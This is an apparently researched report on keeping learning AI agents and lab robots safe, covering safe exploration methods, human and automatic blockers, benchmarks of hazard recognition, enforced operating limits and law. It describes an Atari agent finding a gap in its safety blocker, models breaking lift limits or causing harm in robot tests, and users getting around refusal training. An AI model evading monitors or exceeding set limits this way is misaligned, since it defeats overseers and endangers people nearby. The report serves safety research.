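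Now suppose the doors lock behind the agent. If it picks the left door with probability p, its chance of being stuck in the bad room is p if that room is on the left and 1 − p if it is on the right. The two add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. The agent can stay safe by opening neither door, but then it earns nothing. More computing power won't help, because nothing distinguishes the doors. A huge penalty for choosing the bad room won't help either, because the agent learns about the penalty only by going in.

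Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They also criticise scoring an agent only against the best it could do from its current position, as some researchers do, because this hides the problem. An agent locked in the bad room gets a perfect score, since nothing it does there makes any difference.

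The usual guarantees for exploration assume ergodicity, meaning that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. But Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) argue in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them properly. Their method allows only plans from which the agent can return, even if this rules out better ones. It explored better than standard methods in tests that included a Martian terrain problem.

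An agent can escape the two-door argument only with outside information, such as help from a person or a rule about how quickly results can change.

### Expanding outwards from a safe setting

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, a form of Bayesian optimisation that tries only settings it can show to be safe. The method assumes that similar settings have similar results.

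Suppose a therapist wants to find the best strength of electrical stimulation for a patient, and a score below some threshold means that the treatment hurts. SafeOpt needs at least one safe setting to start from. It also needs a slope limit L, the most that the score can change when the setting changes by one unit. It then repeats four steps:

1. A Gaussian process uses the results so far to give each setting a range that very probably contains its true score.
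2. SafeOpt adds a new setting x′ to the safe set if, for some setting x that is already in it,

   (bottom of the range at x) − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ threshold.

3. Within the safe set, it finds the settings that might be the best and those where a good result would show that further settings are safe.
4. It tries whichever of these has the widest range.

If the score at setting 10 is at least 1.0 above the threshold and the slope limit is 0.5, the score can't fall below the threshold within a distance of 1.0 / 0.5 = 2, so settings 8 to 12 are safe. If SafeOpt then tries 12 and finds that the score there is at least 1.6 above the threshold, the safe set extends to 12 + 1.6 / 0.5 = 15.2.

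Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability users choose in advance, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and gets as close as users want to the best setting it can reach safely. But it can't cross a range of unsafe settings. If it starts below 20, settings 20 to 22 are unsafe, and the best setting is 30, it will never reach 30.

SafeOpt made very few unsafe choices in tests on two sets of existing records. One set contained muscle responses to spinal stimulation in injured rats. The other contained film ratings, and a film counted as unsafe if the user rated it below the average for all films. For a user who loved *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four recommendations were all safe. The fourth recommendation from a standard method with no safety rule was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold.

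### When the slope limit is wrong

If the true slope in the example can be as steep as 1.0, the score at setting 12 could be 1.0 below the threshold, even though SafeOpt treats that setting as safe. A cautious therapist might enter a limit of 5 instead. SafeOpt could then move only 0.2 from setting 10, or not at all if the dial has only whole numbers. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that people usually don't know the slope limit and that a worst-case value is typically too large for the safe set to grow.

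SafeOpt can also work without a slope limit by relying on the ranges from the Gaussian process, but safety then depends entirely on whether those ranges are right. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2015) used this variant to tune the controller of a small drone.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) found that the ranges SafeOpt relies on are often not calculated the way its safety proof requires. In the proof, the width of each range depends partly on a limit on the function's norm, a measure of how large and uneven the function can be. Every implementation the researchers knew of had instead used a rule of thumb, such as two standard deviations either side of the prediction. When they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function with that rule and a correct slope limit, it tried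 at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs.

Their alternative checks safety without the Gaussian process, using only the slope limit and the largest possible measurement error. If a reading is 1.2 above the threshold and the error is at most 0.2, the true score is at least 1.0 above the threshold. The rest of the calculation is the same as before. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) applied the method to a safety-critical problem in a car.

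An engineer may well know a slope limit, such as how quickly a temperature or a braking distance can change, but *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that nobody can yet work out a limit on the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge. Fiedler and colleagues also point out that measuring the slope limit takes experiments that must already be safe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the norm from data and proves that its method is safe. The two-door argument implies that any such proof must still rest on an assumption about the settings the agent hasn't tried.

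SafeOpt also assumes that a trial leaves everything as it was, but a rover may drive safely into a crater and be unable to climb out. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta and colleagues, 2016) extends SafeOpt by also requiring that the agent be able to return from wherever it goes, and tests this method on a simulated rover exploring unknown terrain.

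### A person who blocks dangerous actions

A driving instructor with a second brake pedal can step in without knowing a safety limit, such as a maximum slope. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this kind of supervision on agents learning three Atari games, and chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe.

For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person blocked the action and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The blocker replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

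| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Dying on the first level | One per 10,000 frames, compared with 50 without oversight |

Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong blocker also worked on other agents, including one that had been rewarded in earlier training for entering the forbidden zone.

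In Road Runner, dying at the right moment lets a player repeat the easy first level and score more points. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker's training data probably contained too few examples of that position for it to detect the danger. The agent found this gap by trying many different things and repeating whatever scored well, which didn't require understanding the blocker. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate to a twentieth of its previous level.

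Penalties alone worked worse. Agents that lost points for catastrophes but could still cause them never completely stopped causing them. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a forbidden action at a dangerous moment drifted between one in a billion and 30%. The agent avoided the zone for so long that it forgot the penalty, and had to enter again to relearn it. A blocker therefore has to stay in place after training.

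### How much watching does it take?

Saunders and colleagues estimate the person's time as

time per frame × frames watched per catastrophe × catastrophes needed to train the blocker.

Supervising the Pong agent took about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per attempt to enter the forbidden zone × 120 attempts). This was short because the new agent kept trying to enter the zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, it tried only about once in 100,000 frames. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. Safer agents therefore take longer to supervise, because they provide fewer examples of what to block. For a harder game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, the researchers estimate at least a year.

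They also chose only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. Some catastrophes can't be prevented that late. A Pong player can lose a point because of a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier, and a car on ice may be unable to avoid a crash by the time anyone brakes.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) tries to reduce the work in training robots. A second agent learns when to take over from the robot, what to do and when to hand back control, while a person remains as a backstop. This saves labour, but the person must then watch for rare failures of two systems, which people are bad at. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) discusses two crashes of self-driving cars in which the main problem was people not using the safeguards properly, rather than the override failing. In one of them, US investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

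### An agent that assumes the worst

Instead of waiting for a supervisor to intervene, an agent can let a mentor choose its actions. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, see a safety advantage in this because a supervisor may not realise that an unfamiliar series of actions will end in disaster. A mentor doesn't have to understand the agent's plan, and is unlikely to cause such a complicated disaster by accident.

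Cohen and Hutter's agent considers many models of how the world might work and gives each a probability. It takes the most probable ones until they cover a chosen share of its belief, such as 95%. It then picks the plan that does best in the worst of those models. Suppose it is choosing between a new route and a familiar one:

| Model of the world | Probability | Value of new route | Value of familiar route |
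|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is sound | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The bridge is slow | 37% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The bridge will collapse | 3% | 0 | 0.5 |

An ordinary agent would take the new route, which is worth 0.58 on average, compared with 0.56 for the familiar one. The pessimistic agent considers only the first two models, which cover 97% of its belief. The worst case across them is 0.1 for the new route and 0.5 for the familiar one, so it takes the familiar one. It ignores the third model, and would have to cover more than 97% of its belief to take account of a collapse.

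An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so the mentor has to do the exploring. At each step, the agent picks one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers to the mentor if the mentor's score beats the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin. For example, if the agent's worst case is 0.5, the mentor would get 0.8, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent defers 15% of the time. It also defers whenever its own worst case is zero.

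Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event in a very broad class, people can make the agent pessimistic enough that it will almost certainly never be the first to cause that event. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent, so this guarantee can cover disasters that designers haven't thought of.

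The guarantee covers only unprecedented events. If the mentor wipes a database once, the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same. The guarantee also assumes that the agent's list of models includes the true one, and a list broad enough to make that safe to assume is too big for any computer to work through. Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations will keep some of the benefits.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

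In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent only has to recognise when a situation is unlike those it has asked about before, so it does not need the long list of models.

They measure success by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for the whole period, which is the product of the chances of avoiding one at each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of surviving them all. The total risk across all steps therefore has to become small, not just the average risk per step.

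Their first theorem shows that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many groups, where an answer about one group gives no information about the others. For example, suppose an agent meets a million situations spread over 10,000 groups, has asked about hardly any of the groups, and guesses wrongly half the time. Even if each wrong guess has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has about a 1 in 270,000 chance of avoiding one over 500,000 wrong guesses.

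The second theorem shows when asking does work. If the mentor follows a rule simple enough for an agent to learn in a setting without catastrophes, an agent can also learn it safely in a setting with them. As the number of steps grows, both the extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which the agent asks fall to zero. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent keeps a weighted list of rules that the mentor might be following, and uses it to propose an action.
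2. It looks for the most similar situation in which it asked because it was unsure and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If even that situation is too different, it asks. Otherwise it goes ahead.
4. It also asks at random from time to time and lowers the weight of rules that got the answer wrong.

The random questions keep wrong actions rare, and the similarity check limits the damage when they happen. The check relies on the assumption that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. This assumption, called local generalisation, resembles SafeOpt's slope limit. The agent doesn't need to know the limit, but it needs a sensible measure of similarity. If the risk of cancer jumped when a spot on an X-ray passed 3 mm, then spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would not count as similar.

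In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards. Their agent starts with no knowledge, gets no second chance, and may never see the same situation twice. It still comes to earn nearly as much per step as its mentor, while asking less and less often. The number of questions over T steps grows at most in proportion to

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)),

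where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, this gives:

| n | Questions in a million steps | Length of run in which 1% of steps need a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 (3%) | 10⁸ steps |
| 10 | 534,000 (53%) | 10⁴⁴ steps |
| 100 | 934,000 (93%) | 10⁴⁰⁴ steps |

The agent has to ask about every region of the space of situations, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dividing each dimension into ten parts gives 10 regions for one dimension and 10 billion for ten. These are upper limits, so a real agent might need far fewer questions. But Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

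Both results also compare the agent only with its mentor, so if the mentor is reckless, the agent may be just as reckless. The 2024 paper suggests that if nobody can do a dangerous job safely, it may be better not to use AI for it.

### Do the guarantees cover language models?

None of these guarantees applies directly to an agent built on an LLM. One reason is that similar text can have very different effects. A command that deletes a temporary folder may differ by a single space from one that deletes everything on the disk. Plaut and colleagues' theorem allows any description of a situation, so the agent doesn't have to compare commands letter by letter. But someone would have to find a description in which similar situations carry similar risks, and a reliable way to notice unfamiliar ones, which the 2025 paper calls a major open problem. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see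 everything relevant. The same command may be harmless if a backup exists and disastrous if it doesn't, and the agent may not know whether there is one.

Unlike the agent in the theorem, which has to learn everything from its mentor, an LLM has already read about many deleted databases, so it doesn't need to ask whether deleting one is bad. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions. However, their proof doesn't cover this, and LLM agents don't always use what they know in time, as the cancelled flights in Liu and colleagues' tests showed.

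KnowNo's guarantee works with an LLM, but it still allows some mistakes. With a target of 85% on each task, the chance of getting ten independent tasks all right is about 20%, which is far too low for actions that nobody can reverse.

Blocking is more promising for software agents than for cars, because a command can usually wait. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the system could hold an action that might lead somewhere new until a person has time to review it. An automatic blocker could handle routine cases, but training an agent against it is risky because the agent may find its gaps, as the Road Runner agent did. A person who approves one command at a time may also miss the harm in a series of commands that each look harmless.

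Making a mistake reversible is often easier than predicting it. If an agent works on a copy of a database and deletes it by mistake, replacing the copy takes a few minutes, so the agent can learn by ordinary trial and error. A copy doesn't help with a payment or an email to a customer, so an agent with serious doubts about either should ask before sending it.

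## What are the physical risks, and what keeps agents within limits?

An agent can practise on a copy of a database, but there is no spare copy of a person standing next to a robot. Physical work carries four main risks, which need different safeguards:

| Risk | Example | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe instructions | An agent tells a machine to heat a flammable solvent in an open container | Operating limits that software enforces, approval by an expert, interlocks |
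| Unnoticed faults | A pipette delivers too little liquid, so every result is wrong | Simulation before execution, control samples, complete logs |
| Harm to people near robots | A robot arm carries a knife over someone's hand | Limits on speed and force, sensors that stop the robot, review of each action |
| Deliberate misuse | A customer wants an automated laboratory to make something harmful | Screening of customers and orders, refusal by the model |

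An interlock is a device that stops equipment whatever the software is doing, such as a switch that cuts a robot's power when someone opens the door of its enclosure. It works even if the agent is badly wrong, but it responds only to what it measures, so a door switch can't detect that the robot is about to mix two chemicals that react violently.

Few laboratory accidents caused by AI agents are public, and accident statistics may not reveal them. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites US Chemical Safety Board figures of 57 deaths and 227 serious injuries from accidental releases between April 2020 and July 2024, but the figures don't show whether AI advice contributed to any of them. The incidents researchers have reported are mostly minor, such as robot arms hitting a table during a test.

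### Do models recognise laboratory hazards?

Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on laboratory safety. GPT-4o answered up to 87% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The models did worse, with none scoring above 70%, when they were given 404 written descriptions of laboratory situations and had to list the hazards themselves.

The small GPT-4o mini had the highest score on that task, partly because it listed more hazards than the others. When every model had to list the same number, the full GPT-4o did better. The models were also better at naming common hazards (70% on average) than at spotting ways people might use equipment wrongly (53%). Letting them look up reference documents often made their answers worse. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the scores are weak evidence about today's best ones.

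*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 164 tasks, using pictures from a robot's head, body and wrist cameras. The tasks take place at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, and range from harmless tasks to ones a robot should refuse. Models answered multiple-choice questions, then had to identify the hazards, explain how those hazards could cause harm and plan the task safely.

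| | Multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.2 (best on open answers) | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 |

GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet did equally well on multiple-choice questions but differed by almost 10 points on open answers, so a laboratory shouldn't choose a model by its multiple-choice score. On the two most dangerous levels of task, even the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, underestimated the danger 23% of the time, while people did so 5.5% of the time. Models tended to focus on solid, high-contrast objects and miss transparent glassware. Sharper images and close-up views from a wrist camera helped, so better cameras might prevent some of these mistakes.

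The test also suggests caution about using one model to approve another's plans. When GPT-4o judged its own plans, it gave them an average score of 78 out of 100, but only 33% of the plans matched what experts would do.

Both benchmarks score only answers, so a model can do well on them without showing that it would act on what it knows, notice a leak while doing something else, or stop in time.

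### Robots near people

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, built the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark from US emergency department reports and typical limits on what robots can do. In one written example, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in such situations 92% of the time on average. The best models correctly judged whether a proposed action would make things better or worse only 74% of the time. Most models were also worse at recognising risks in videos than in text, with a gap of 40% for GPT-5.

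Another part of the benchmark gives the model a limit, such as a maximum of 10 kg per arm, and a picture of several objects. The model must point to the ones the robot can safely lift. Models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They had particular trouble with the shape of the robot's gripper. Longer reasoning reduced violations, but a robot has little time to reason when it is about to hit someone.

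In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced a newer version, ASIMOV-Agentic, for models that direct a robot's movements through tool calls. It tests whether these models refuse unsafe calls, recognise impossible tasks and ask a person when unsure. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's latest model of this kind stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only when the area was clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this ability to stop for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A workplace would still need a certified sensor that stops the robot independently of the model. *ARC* (2026) adds that passing ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't certify a whole robot or determine what the robot may do at a particular site.

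In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had current models control robot arms directly. Their benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. In one task, a cat jumps into a laundry basket just as the robot is about to put a dumbbell in it. The researchers counted both actual harm and dangerous actions, such as moving a knife over a hand.

They then added three automatic checks, in which a fast model reviews the task, each action, and each gripper release or pour within a longer action. The model uses the current camera images to give each request a safety score. An approval covers only that request, so the model controlling the arm never has general permission to move it.

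| Model | Harm in simulation | With checks | Harm on real arm | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | Not tested | Not tested |

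Zhu and colleagues measured task time for two models, and the checks added less than 2% to it. The checks reduced harm for every model, but 13 tasks are too few to show that a robot is safe. A robot that caused harm on 20% of tasks would have about a 5% chance of completing 13 without harm.

Some of the remaining harm came from poor control of the arm. Grok 4.7 hit the table and the camera on the robot's wrist. GPT-6 Luna moved the arm so unpredictably in early trials that the researchers left it out of the real-robot tests. Reviewing a planned action doesn't help much if the arm then moves somewhere else, so such a robot also needs limits on speed and force.

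The four models that caused no harm with the checks completed 11 of the 13 real tasks. They mostly refused or never properly started the other two, which were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined such tasks. Refusing is safer, but a robot that stops whenever a person is nearby can't assist a surgeon or a cook.

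### Faults that spoil results

An unnoticed mistake can ruin months of research even if it injures nobody. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a Google system that keeps a detailed software model of a laboratory's equipment and contents. VERID simulates each part of a procedure from the laboratory's current state before the robots run it. It can reject a plan to draw liquid from an empty well or to use more pipette tips than are left.

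In one test, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned at least 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so the simulation rejected the move. The agent used seven tips instead.

Simulation didn't catch a fault in another test, where an agent diluted dyes in 11 steps. Each step should have halved the concentration, but for most of the dyes the concentration fell by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. At 1.45 per step, the last sample would be about 60 times weaker than the first instead of 2,048 times. If a biologist tested doses of a drug this way, the lowest dose would be about 34 times stronger than intended.

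The agent noticed the discrepancy and suspected poor mixing. A person then watched a side-view video and saw that the tips were too close to the bottom of the wells, where dense dye had collected and some tips were partly blocked. Raising the tips by 1.5 mm and mixing over a greater depth brought the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99.

In the test with the trough, the agent found the cause of a fault by itself. The eighth tip seemed to deliver too little dye, so the agent repeated the procedure but left the first tip out of the mixing instead of the eighth. The low reading moved to the first tip. In each run, the tip left out of the mixing had delivered the right amount, while the seven tips used for mixing had dye on their inner walls, which added about 41% to what they delivered. These tests used only dye and water, so they don't show how well an agent would diagnose faults with living cells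 or reactive chemicals.

### Operating limits that software enforces

A command can be valid code and still cause an explosion. *Safe-SDL* (February 2026) calls this the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" and proposes closing it with limits that software checks while the equipment runs.

Engineers first write down the conditions in which the laboratory may operate, such as maximum temperatures and combinations of chemicals to avoid. For conditions that change continuously, a method called a control barrier function slows the equipment as it approaches a limit. Suppose a reactor must stay below 100 °C. The margin of safety is h = 100 − T, where T is the temperature. The controller requires

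dh/dt ≥ −γh,

which means that the temperature may rise by at most γ × (100 − T) degrees per minute. If γ is 0.1, the reactor can heat by up to 4 degrees per minute at 60 °C but only 1 degree per minute at 90 °C. If the agent asks for 3 degrees per minute at 90 °C, the controller allows 1. If the agent asks for half a degree, the controller changes nothing.

The guarantee holds only if the equipment can carry out the controller's commands. If a reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, turning the heater off won't keep the temperature below 100 °C. Someone must therefore work out from the chemistry a limit low enough that the cooling system can always keep up. The controller would also fail if its thermometer were faulty, so a laboratory needs a separate cut-off with its own sensor.

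Safe-SDL treats each operation like a database transaction. The system reserves the equipment, simulates the operation, tests the result against the limits, and only then carries it out and confirms the outcome. If any stage fails, the system cancels the operation and tries to restore the earlier state. Unlike a database, a laboratory can't always restore its earlier state, for example after two chemicals have been mixed, so the checks before execution matter most.

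A simpler protection is to restrict which commands are available to the agent. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent choose only from commands that engineers have reviewed, and checks that every value is within its permitted range before the command reaches a machine. During an experiment, the agent can't rewrite the code that controls the equipment. The drivers in Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard enforce limits similarly. Neither system detects when a series of permitted commands adds up to a dangerous experiment unless someone has written a rule for it.

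### The University of Toronto system

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, combined automatic checks with approval by an expert. Their agent used an instrument that separates the substances in a sample and helps identify them by mass. Chemists had prepared 28 small wells, 24 with different types and amounts of oxidant and four as controls, to find out which made the most of a certain dye. The agent chose which well to measure next and interpreted the results. It worked as follows:

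1. The agent drafted limits for the whole campaign, including its goal, the measuring method, the allowed wells and the maximum number of measurements, called injections.
2. An expert approved the limits once and separately turned on a switch that let the agent run the instrument.
3. For each injection, software on the laboratory's server checked the switch, the emergency stop and the approved limits.
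4. The server then confirmed that the sample existed and belonged to a project the agent could use.
5. Software on the instrument's computer checked that the method was on its own approved list and that the instrument was available.
6. If the run failed to start, the agent got an error message.

The agent had no other way to reach the instrument. In one stretch of almost eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results without a message from the researcher.

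The software refused or delayed 12 of 465 tool calls. In one case, the agent tried to make a measurement before the researcher had turned on the switch, then posted its request for the researcher to review. The other 11 refusals or delays prevented practical problems, such as measuring a well twice or overfilling the queue. The agent never requested an unapproved method or exceeded its limit, so the campaign didn't show how those checks would work against an agent that did.

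The campaign showed that a limit could be changed without going through the approval process. About 20 minutes after approving a maximum of 20 injections, the researcher decided to have every well measured and raised the limit to 30. The system had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went directly into the database. The researcher was entitled to make this decision, but someone could change a limit the same way by mistake, and so could an intruder. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the increase was unnecessary. Another 12 injections, 11 of them before the campaign was approved, took place outside it and didn't count towards the limit.

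A better system would send every amendment through the same approval process as the original limits. It could also keep a separate count of the agent's injections across all campaigns.

The campaign measured every well, so it couldn't show how good the agent's choices were. The researchers therefore replayed it with stored results, and the agent, built on Claude Opus 5, saw each result only after selecting that well. The agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. At 15 minutes per injection, that difference would save almost two hours. The agent found the best well in every replay with a limit of eight or more injections.

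Random order is easy to beat, though. The best well contained the largest amount of one of the six oxidant systems, so testing the largest amount of each would have found it within six injections. That rule is easier to pick with hindsight, but the researchers say that fixed schedules and Bayesian optimisation would be fairer comparisons. In the one replay that allowed 28 injections, the agent went through the plate in order and reached the best well only on the 21st. A limit can therefore affect how an agent searches as well as what it is allowed to do.

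Liu and colleagues didn't test the emergency stop, which blocks new runs but doesn't interrupt one that has already started. Their checks also don't assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous. The lack of a hazard assessment mattered little here because people had prepared the reactions and the agent only measured them, but it would matter much more if the agent could choose and mix the chemicals.

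### Approving each step or the whole campaign

If an expert had approved each of the agent's 20 injections separately, the agent would have had to wait overnight or the expert would have had to stay awake. People who approve many similar requests may also stop reading them carefully. Approving the campaign once lets the expert focus on the limits, where attention is most useful, provided that everything within those limits is acceptable.

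An expert can judge whether all the experiments open to an agent are safe when it has 28 wells to choose from and one method for measuring them. If an agent may instead mix any three of ten chemicals at any of five temperatures, there are 120 ways to choose the chemicals, and the expert would be approving 600 possible experiments at once. Nobody is likely to consider them all, and one dangerous combination is enough to cause an accident.

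A laboratory could have an expert approve routine measurements once for the whole campaign, but review each new mixture, each increase in scale and anything else that could cause serious or irreversible harm. Software can do some of these reviews, such as Zhu and colleagues' check before a robot opens its gripper. The software needs testing first, because it adds little protection if it misses the same hazards as the agent.

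Approval also helps only if the expert understands the request. A request such as "Run protocol 17" gives the expert almost nothing to assess. In a good request, the agent would state what it plans to mix, the largest quantities and highest temperature it would use, and the worst plausible outcome.

### Deliberate misuse

Approval by the person in charge doesn't help if that person intends harm. Automation could also let someone carry out work without the practical skills it normally requires, especially if an outside laboratory accepts experiments over the internet. Safeguards therefore have to involve people and companies that the user doesn't control.

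A laboratory that sells automated experiments can verify who its customers are and why they want the work done. Model developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, though determined users sometimes get around this training. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and investigate suspicious customers. These checks are important because many biological projects depend on made-to-order DNA.

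Screening that only checks for similarity to known sequences may miss new sequences designed by AI. Delley and colleagues recommend tools that also assess what a sequence might do. They also propose having VERID flag any procedure that involves making DNA or RNA, which it does not yet do. Screening also produces false alarms, because researchers developing vaccines and treatments have good reasons to order parts of dangerous organisms. A person then needs reliable information about the customer to decide whether the order is legitimate.

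### What the law requires

General laws on machines, workplaces and faulty products already cover many of these risks. These are the main rules in the EU, the US and the UK:

| | EU | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | The Machinery Directive requires manufacturers to assess and reduce risks. A new regulation is due to replace it in January 2027. | There is no federal workplace standard specific to robots. Industry has a voluntary one. | The Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008 impose duties similar to the EU directive's. |
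| Workplace safety | Employers must assess risks and protect workers. | Employers must deal with recognised serious hazards, and laboratories that use hazardous chemicals need a written safety plan. | The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and rules on hazardous substances require employers to control risks. |
| DNA orders | The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025. | A 2024 framework linked federal research funding to screening. A 2025 executive order called for its revision or replacement. | The government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2024. |
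| Faulty products | A new directive covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. | State law applies. | The Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies, but its coverage of software is unclear. |

*The Qualification Doesn't Transfer* reports that ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, had its first major revision in 14 years in February 2025, and that the US adopted a version of it that September. The revised standard drops the term "collaborative robot" and treats collaboration as a property of the application. An arm that is safe handing someone a sponge may be unsafe handing them a knife. This approach is hard to apply to a general-purpose agent, which may start a new application every time someone gives it an instruction.

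Experimental laboratories can also fall outside laws on machinery and AI. EU machinery law excludes machines specially built for research and temporary use in a laboratory. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research. A university that builds its own robot and agent for one project may therefore be exempt from both, although it still has to protect its staff.

None of these laws generally requires a person to approve an experiment that an AI has chosen. The US laboratory standard comes closest, because an employer's safety plan must say which procedures need prior approval. The employer chooses those procedures, so a laboratory could add experiments that an agent proposes.

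An AI agent can't be liable, so responsibility falls on people and organisations. If a technician is injured while following an agent's instruction, the employer may be responsible for failing to control the risk, and the manufacturer may be responsible if its product was defective. In the US, workers' compensation normally pays an injured employee without proof of fault but prevents most lawsuits against the employer. The employee may still be able to sue the company that made the robot or software.

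If the agent damages only the laboratory's own instrument, the contracts with its suppliers will probably determine who pays, because the EU's product liability rules don't cover property used exclusively for professional purposes. In either case, the parties would need to establish what the agent requested, which checks it passed and who set its limits. A change made outside the approval process, like the one in Toronto, could lead to a dispute over who set the limits.
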